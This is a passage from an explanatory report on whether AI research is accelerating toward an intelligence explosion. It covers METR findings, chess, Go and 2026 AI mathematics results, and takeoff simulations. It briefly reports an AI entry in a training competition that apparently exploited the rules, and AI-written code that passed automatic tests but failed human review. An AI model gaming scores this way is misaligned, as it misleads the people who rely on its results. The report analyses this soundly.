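This comparison probably understates AI's total contribution. OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, which METR had already tested by February 2026, rather than with no AI. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with a period that began in March 2024. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be higher than the survey implies, though not much higher.

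The answer also depends on which of METR's estimates is right. Experiments at twice their trend level and the speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey would together explain nearly all of an acceleration of 1.4 (1.24 × 1.11 ≈ 1.38), but would leave much of an acceleration of 1.9 unexplained. Neither calculation uses measurements of Anthropic's spending on experiments, which would help more than further modelling.

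If Anthropic paid for more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be an indirect cause of the extra progress. But an acceleration that depends on more and more chips for experiments is weaker evidence that a software intelligence explosion is possible, because in that scenario progress accelerates while hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed on whether progress could accelerate without more chips. Small experiments may reveal too little about how methods work at the largest scales, though researchers may find better ways to extrapolate from them.

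Google's recovery is another reason to doubt that AI assistance is already the main determinant of progress. Tadepalli had stopped considering DeepMind a leading competitor because he expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger internal models to keep those companies ahead. Google's newest releases then largely closed the gap in public models, even though its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to the level METR described at Anthropic. Tadepalli acknowledges that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

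### Naam's critique

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he disputes that this process is close to sustaining itself. He estimates from the available data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to reach that point. He also argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and that some of AI's contribution may only offset the growing difficulty of research.

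Naam published this essay in September, before METR's assessment. His statement that there were no signs of runaway acceleration is still compatible with METR's finding, because a loop too weak to sustain itself could still double the pace. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but, unlike Naam, think the newest systems are likely approaching it. The loop will be weaker while people still do much of the work than when AI does nearly all of it, so its present strength may be a poor guide to its strength after full automation. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

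In a second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs inside companies. The extrapolations use models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate horizons that METR has not measured directly. At 80 per cent reliability, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

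A gap like this should not be surprising, because METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In its 2025 tests on real software projects, an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real research work would delay the arrival of a given real-world ability without changing the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at a doubling time of four months, real research work would be about 20 months behind the extrapolated benchmarks. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow and forecasts based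 on benchmarks will increasingly overstate what AI can do in a real laboratory.

Noah Smith, who published the first essay on his blog, sees the stakes differently. He is undecided about an explosion but thinks AI will probably become strongly superhuman in most or all areas even without one.

### The next year and beyond human experts

Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress is now twice what it was before October 2025. If that pace holds, the next twelve months will bring as much progress as two years at the earlier pace. If it instead doubles again smoothly over those twelve months, they will bring about 2.9 years' worth. The difference is no larger than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the present pace. In the following year, a steady pace would bring another two years' worth of progress, while continued doubling would bring about 5.8.

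The measured doubling is therefore more useful for forecasting 2027 than for forecasting 2028 or later. It is a reason to expect more progress at Anthropic in the next year than the older trend implies, though perhaps only slightly more if the lowest estimates are correct. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration during that year. But a ratio between two periods cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second one. Part of the effect may also be yet to come, because training runs are long and models first used for the research in the autumn had little time to affect the results METR saw.

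Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns AI's progress toward automating AI research. Many people who think superhuman AI across nearly all cognitive work is a long way off already accept that AI research may be automated soon. They expect the delay to come afterwards, because other fields may require data that companies can collect only slowly. A doubling in the pace of progress on well-specified tasks therefore gives them little reason to change their minds.

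Human performance also fails as a measure of AI progress above the level of the best experts. A time horizon of a hundred years would refer to a project that no individual could finish, so METR would have to estimate its length from how long teams take, or from opinion. A task that no person or team could do would have no human completion time. The Epoch index can in principle continue past this level if a person or program can check a model's answers to problems that people have not solved. Judgement is harder to test. METR's staff could tell that the AI-designed evaluations were not useful, but once a model designs evaluations better than any of them could, their ratings may no longer indicate how much better it has become.

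## Chess, Go and mathematics after AI passed leading humans

Chess and Go programs can be rated by playing one another, even when no human can compete with them. Both games therefore have records of AI progress below and above human level. Mathematics has had such a record since 2026, when AI proved theorems that leading mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800 Elo points, the level of a human beginner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not prove that a program is stronger overall. Programs passed the best humans by rating in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. The highest human rating was then Kasparov's 2851, and no human had exceeded 2882 by 2020. Programs had taken about 49 years to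 go from beginner level to above the best human rating.

The trend in chess ratings hardly changed when programs reached the level of the best humans. The best program's rating rose by an average of 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. At that rate it would have reached about 3500 in 2020, and the actual rating in July 2020 was 3558. The 1957 figure comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts could not find, but an error of 200 points in it would change the average by only about four points a year. A player rated 3558 should score about 98 per cent against one rated 2882, if ratings from games between programs are comparable with human ratings.

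AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses better data, from 1984 to 2018, and treats the growth as a straight line. The only notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and came partly from the testers' switch to faster computers. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) also finds steady growth on fixed hardware, where the chess program Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration.

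A forecaster in 1997 could therefore have predicted the next two decades of computer chess quite well. But people made nearly all the improvements, and a language model is credited in only one change to Stockfish's main code. The steady trend shows that progress can continue past the best humans, but because chess programs don't write better chess programs, it provides no evidence about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

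### Go

Computer Go progressed much less evenly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968 and reports that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against trainee professionals, but only with an 11-stone head start.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains that chess programs could use faster processors to search further ahead, but from about 2000 to 2006 the extra computing power no longer helped Go programs much. A new search method changed that in 2006, and programmers began to try deep neural networks in late 2014. The table gives approximate ratings from a Google DeepMind (2017) chart.

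| Program | Date | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | 1,900 |
| AlphaGo, against the European champion Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | Early 2017 | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Over 5,000 |

At the pace of computer chess, gaining the 1,200 points that separated the first AlphaGo from Crazy Stone would have taken more than 25 years. Hardware accounts for some of that gap, since AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. But more hardware doesn't explain the later gains, because AlphaGo Zero needed far less hardware than the version that beat Lee.

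The blog post *Truth from zero* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best human. AlphaGo was roughly as strong as the best human in March 2016, so AlphaGo programs took about 19 months to build a lead more than twice as large as the one chess programs built in 14 years. Nobody could have predicted this from the ratings of earlier Go programs, because the methods responsible were not yet in use.

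The same methods made less difference in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing itself. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AI Impacts puts its rating at just under 3,500, about three years ahead of the straight-line trend. Chess programs already made good use of their computing power, which may have left less room for a jump.

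AlphaGo Zero is also a small, closed example of the repetition in Good's argument, since each improvement gave it a stronger opponent to learn from. According to Discover Magazine's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, it started with random moves and took 36 hours to overtake the version that beat Lee. A longer run with a larger network took 21 days to overtake Master, and the remaining 19 days of that run added only about 330 points. The program improved its play but not its learning method, which DeepMind's researchers had designed.

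### Mathematics in 2026

Contest scores gave little indication of what AI would do in mathematics in 2026. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Someone extending those scores that autumn could have predicted at most a perfect score for 2026. Contest problems also have known solutions that a very good student can find in hours.

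Tests on research problems suggested a slower transition. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten such problems in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* said the immediate lesson was that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

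OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

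On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of all those attempted. Another 27 per cent of the 372 were solved in special cases. For 42 per cent of the 372, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

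One manuscript concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a strip. The manuscript ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the full hypothesis. About six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis found with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

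AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, and the hypothesis held that the time required by any method must also grow exponentially. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to n, the number of switches.

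Human understanding lagged behind the proofs. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo and Paturi joined the team reviewing OpenAI's result. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team rewrote it before publication.

The fourth result concerns the number of operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices, which grows as a power of n. By METR's figures, people had lowered the best proved exponent to 2.3755 by 1990, and six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only another 0.0024, to about 2.371. A curve fitted to that record would have put the limit near 2.37, while many researchers expected it to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, a reduction about fifty times as large as those six improvements combined. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and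 Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Mathematicians now know the limit exactly, but the record of past improvements had given no indication of it.

### Discovery rates

Individual successes don't show how much faster a whole field is progressing. METR's August note compared public records of discoveries before and after January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient.

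| Record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Vulnerabilities reported by Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| Combinatorics papers submitted per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

Danger may not have risen in proportion to the number of reports. METR found less acceleration among severe vulnerabilities. In one database, the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the number disclosed rose 45 per cent. However, attackers can exploit a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a dramatic rise in high-severity and critical reports around late March, when Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model.

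Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, so METR also checked lists of famous open problems. AI had helped solve three of them in 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. A longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős has a poor baseline for the rate of solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

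METR tracked seven algorithmic records, including Stockfish's rating and the matrix multiplication exponent, and found no acceleration. This puzzled METR because a research team had reported in January that a simple AI system improved the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to improve algorithms, that AI may suit some kinds of problem better than others, or that companies may keep algorithmic discoveries secret.

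The matrix multiplication record improved dramatically within about two months of the note, so the earlier lack of progress was poor evidence about what AI would do next, at least for a problem that an AI company chose to work on.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks AI research will follow the same path as mathematics. He accepts Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. But AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and Patel thinks AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of solved conjectures gives them only part of what they want, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a training method produces a better model.

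Patel also thinks much progress in AI comes from persistence and from combining known ideas, which current systems do well. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many of its components already existed, and a researcher he knows argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. If AI systems found such combinations quickly, Patel expects AI would advance as much in a single year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

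The argument assumes that AI research has good automatic checks. Cindy Wu objected on X that the hard part is defining a measure that captures what researchers want and that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that several such measures exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that good learning methods tend to work well beyond the task that inspired them. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it is also useful for images.

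These measures are real but weaker than a proof checker. Lean accepts no false proof of the statement it receives, although someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. AI experiments give noisy results. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed changes to a training method help, and that an experiment passes 80 per cent of the good changes and 5 per cent of the useless ones. It would pass 16 good changes and 49 useless ones. Repeating the experiment on those 65 would leave about 13 good and two or three useless, but would use more computing power. A change that helps a small model may also fail at full scale, where one test can take months.

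Public competitions directly test Patel's claim because they score entries automatically. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of text prediction as quickly as possible, which is almost exactly Patel's first measure. By August METR had found five contributions credited to AI, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress, though some contestants may have used AI without saying so. In another competition, an AI system cut the best time for training an image classifier by about 23 per cent, but a later AI entry raised concerns that it had exploited the rules, as Wu's objection would predict.

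An AI can also pass a test yet fall well short of doing useful work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The useless evaluations that models designed for METR in November are especially relevant, because designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure.

Patel's premise therefore seems about right for making training faster or cheaper, but doubtful for deciding which abilities a new model should have and whether it has them. AI research could still speed up a lot, since AI companies could automate the first kind of work and keep people on the second. But the speed of progress in mathematics is not a good estimate for AI research as a whole, because the slower work, which is harder to check, would increasingly limit overall progress.

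### Consequences outside each field

Even if AI completely masters a field, the effect elsewhere may be small. Silver and colleagues noted that the earlier superhuman chess programs were so specialised that adapting them to other problems took significant human effort. Mathematics is closer than chess to science and engineering, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. He had no doubt that some would eventually have practical value if mathematicians came to understand the ideas.

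In an extreme case, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned an assumption behind decades of theory without speeding up any 3-SAT calculation that anyone could run. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than any computer could store.

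These cases all come from fields with clear scoring, which is partly why AI did so well in them and why their histories are available to study. METR notes that a single number for progress generally comes from problems whose answers are easy to check, while physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively. AI could still have a lot of room to surpass the best human experts in such fields. But how quickly it would do so is much harder to infer from chess, Go or proof, where a system can find out millions of times whether it has succeeded.

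## Simulations and estimates of the ceiling

No field has data yet on AI research running without people, so forecasters who want numbers have to simulate it. They add a ceiling to growth equations, estimate or guess the parameters, and run the equations forward many times.

### The 2023 takeoff model

In 2023, Davidson used an early simulation of this kind to estimate that AI would take about three years to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. According to his summary for Open Philanthropy, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent. As effective compute rises, AI automates more tasks, which speeds up software research, chip research and the economic growth that funds both.

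With best-guess settings, the transition took about 12 years without help from AI and five years with it. The three-year figure is the median of runs in which Davidson varied the settings at random. A tenth of those runs took less than 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because some combinations of settings are impossible. If human-level AI needs only 100 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, the remaining gap in effective compute can't be more than 100-fold. Runs in which human-level AI is easy to build therefore tend to have fast takeoffs.

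The structure of Davidson's model has held up better than its inputs. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. With his original settings, Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in about 2040. With newer data, its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

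### Three years of progress in one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start roughly where the 2023 model stops, with AI that can do all AI research. They imagine replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that computing hardware stays fixed from then on.

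Their equation for software progress is Jones's, with one addition. Research effort, R, now depends on both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α C^(1−α)

They set α at 0.5, so doubling the labour without adding computing power raises research effort by only about 41 per cent. This weakens the feedback, and r becomes λα/β instead of λ/β. Each doubling of software then takes

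2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p, equal to λα, measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour. To build in a ceiling, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount at every doubling, choosing the amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
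| Response to extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 years of progress means 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. For each run, the simulation draws the distance to the ceiling from a uniform distribution. It draws the other inputs from log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4, for example, is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

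In 57 per cent of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18 per cent it produced at least ten years. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden round these results to 60 and 20 per cent and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

These results are close to what the initial speed-up alone would produce. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. An initial sixfold speed-up that lasted all year would be enough, and under their distribution the chance of a speed-up at least that large is 60 per cent. Ten years of overall progress would require a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17 per cent chance. In the full simulation, runs that accelerate and runs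 that slow down roughly cancel out over a year.

Acceleration makes much more difference over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41 per cent chance of three years of progress within four months, and a 12 per cent chance of ten years. With a constant speed-up, those chances would be 21 per cent and zero.

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mainly on opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up software progress. Their answers imply a speed-up of about 10 times when they judged the total directly, and 28 times when they judged separate causes. A second survey asked researchers how much they would slow down with less computing power, which led to an estimate of 21 times. The equation gives about 15 times, because 30 times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold and 30 times the thinking speed raises it another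 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

Their statement that progress will probably accelerate also follows from the chosen range. A log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6 puts 58 per cent of its probability above 1, regardless of the rest of the model.

Davidson and Houlden tested two variants of their simulation. In the first, developers use some of their software gains to speed up training, so that each new generation arrives in time for the next. The results hardly change, but this variant lets training times shrink indefinitely, so it doesn't test the minimum generation time that Ord expects. The second variant starts before full automation, and AI's contribution grows over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 18 to 32 per cent, mostly because Davidson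 and Houlden assumed higher returns and a more distant ceiling for this variant.

### Changing only the ceiling

Suppose the initial speed-up is 8 and p is 0.3, the median values. Davidson and Houlden assume that software was doubling every three months before the speed-up, so the first doubling after it takes about 11 days. At the old rates, eight doublings of software equal one year of overall progress. Running their equations with different ceilings gives the following amounts of progress in the first year.

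| Starting r | Ceiling 6 years away | Ceiling 11 years away | Ceiling 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.4 | 5.8 years | 10.3 years | 14.7 years |

When r starts at 0.6, progress fades long before the ceiling matters. When it starts at 1.2, raising the ceiling by ten orders of magnitude adds less than two years of progress. When it starts at 2.4, AI uses up most of the available improvement within the year, so the ceiling largely determines the result.

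It would be hard to tell the ceilings apart from early measurements. When r starts at 1.2, software doubles about nine times in the first three months, yet software in the run with the highest ceiling is then only about 16 per cent ahead of software in the run with the lowest.

How r falls matters even more than where the ceiling is. In the middle row, r drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and progress then slows. If r instead stayed at 1.2 all the way, software would reach any of the three ceilings within 11 months, and the first year would bring 6, 11 or 16 years of progress instead of 3.4, 4.4 or 5.2. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption of a steady decline "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse far from the limit because the remaining improvements need huge experiments, or they might hold up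 until software is within a factor of ten of it.

### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden reached their median r of 1.2 by adjusting a single measured value, about 1.4 for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They doubled this value because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after initial training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be designing algorithms for ever-larger machines. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because they expected progress by 2030 to leave fewer improvements to find.

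In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers, using papers as a proxy for research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent range is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold for acceleration. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

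Counting papers misses ideas from other fields. For instance, language models use a component called a residual connection that owes a lot to computer vision, but vision papers don't count as language research. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they report imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

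Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some algorithms, including the transformer, help much more at large scale. Some of the measured software improvement may therefore depend on hardware growth, in which case r would be lower once hardware stopped growing.

All these values also rest on the assumption that experiments expand along with the workforce. Based largely on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of research inputs. If the number of researchers grows but computing power stays fixed, only the remaining third of the effect applies, which divides every estimate by three and brings them all below 1.

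Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for the same reason. If they had divided by three at that step and kept their other adjustments, their median r would have been about 0.5, and progress in the median run would have slowed from the start. Neither correction comes from observing what researchers achieve when their computing power stops growing.

### Whether experiments hold back research

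How severe the shortage of experiments would be depends on how easily thinking can replace them. Better-designed experiments might yield more from the same machines, or researchers might have to test every promising idea at great expense. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used a standard economic formula for research effort:

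F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is computing power for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for fixed computing power, but if σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. In that case, an explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a constant team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

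If a company minimises its costs, σ can be estimated from how it responds to prices. At the four companies, computing power per employee rose by about 2.58 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the price of staff relative to computing power, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. By this estimate, researchers can easily replace computing power.

The second calculation gave almost the opposite answer. It assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so K is the number of such experiments a company can afford. Computing power got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to staff. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra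 experiments.

If this second version is right, more efficient algorithms don't solve the problem. Chan and colleagues explain that these algorithms improve experiments and the largest training runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

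Less extreme values of σ would still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a version of the formula with σ at about 0.83, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. That limit would mainly restrain the faster runs, since the median run above peaks at about 11 times the old pace, but returns would start to fall well before the pace reached the limit.

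### Ceilings from brains, chips and energy

Because the early part of a growth curve is a poor guide to its ceiling, forecasters estimate the ceiling from other facts. For software, they compare AI training with human learning. Davidson and Houlden put the computation a brain performs over years of learning at about 10^24 operations, and guess that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10^28. If that AI and the brain are equally capable, AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

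They then estimate how far the brain itself is from the best possible learner by multiplying a series of possible improvements:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
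| Combining the best traits of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the most detailed argument behind it. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per connection. Nobody knows whether this rule applies to brains, but if it does, a well-trained network could match a person using roughly 30,000 times less computation.

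The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They say this involves a fair amount of guesswork and call it "a massive remaining uncertainty". The largest historical gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2.

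There are good reasons to use a wider range. The simulation assigns no probability to a ceiling less than six years of progress away, yet Davidson and Houlden mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If someone put a 20 per cent chance on the ceiling being less than three years of progress away, and otherwise accepted the simulation, the chance of three years' progress in one year would fall from 57 to about 46 per cent. At the high end, superhuman AI might discover new kinds of AI that this list leaves out. Davidson and Houlden say their model probably underestimates the chances of both very small and very large explosions.

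Chips and energy allow further progress beyond the software ceiling. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far each part of AI development could go before reaching physical limits.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude available | Basis | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Comparison with the brain | About 3 months to train a new model |
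| Better chips | About 6 | Energy needed for computation | Many months to produce new chips |
| More chips, using energy available on Earth | About 5 | Energy supply | Years to build factories |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 9 more | Energy supply | Not estimated |

The estimate for chips relies on Landauer's limit, the least energy a conventional computer must use to erase one bit. Current chip technology might improve a hundredfold, and approaching Landauer's limit would allow about a millionfold improvement in total. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably go further. The last row also has a firm physical basis, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

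Added together, these estimates give about 12 orders of magnitude of growth from software alone, 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips on Earth and 32 with the Sun's full output. If effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, as it has recently, it would reach the limit of 23 orders of magnitude in 23 years, even without an intelligence explosion.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute might, in theory, come to double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as it has recently. One of their reasons is that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so this shows only that some kind of computing machinery can multiply that quickly in nature.

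The slowest processes have the highest ceilings, so an explosion might not be a single continuous surge. In one scenario, software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls. Progress takes off again only much later, when AI and robots have expanded chip production. In another, software never accelerates by itself, and growth starts at an ordinary pace but eventually becomes extremely fast. In either scenario, someone who saw software stall could easily conclude that AI was close to its final level when most of the growth was still to come.

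These limits apply to effective compute, and their implications for intelligence are much less certain. Davidson and colleagues count every thousandfold increase in effective compute as one improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which leaves room for about four more such improvements from software. This assumes that the relationship between effective compute and ability holds across a trillionfold increase, far beyond any existing measurement.

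### The AI Futures Model

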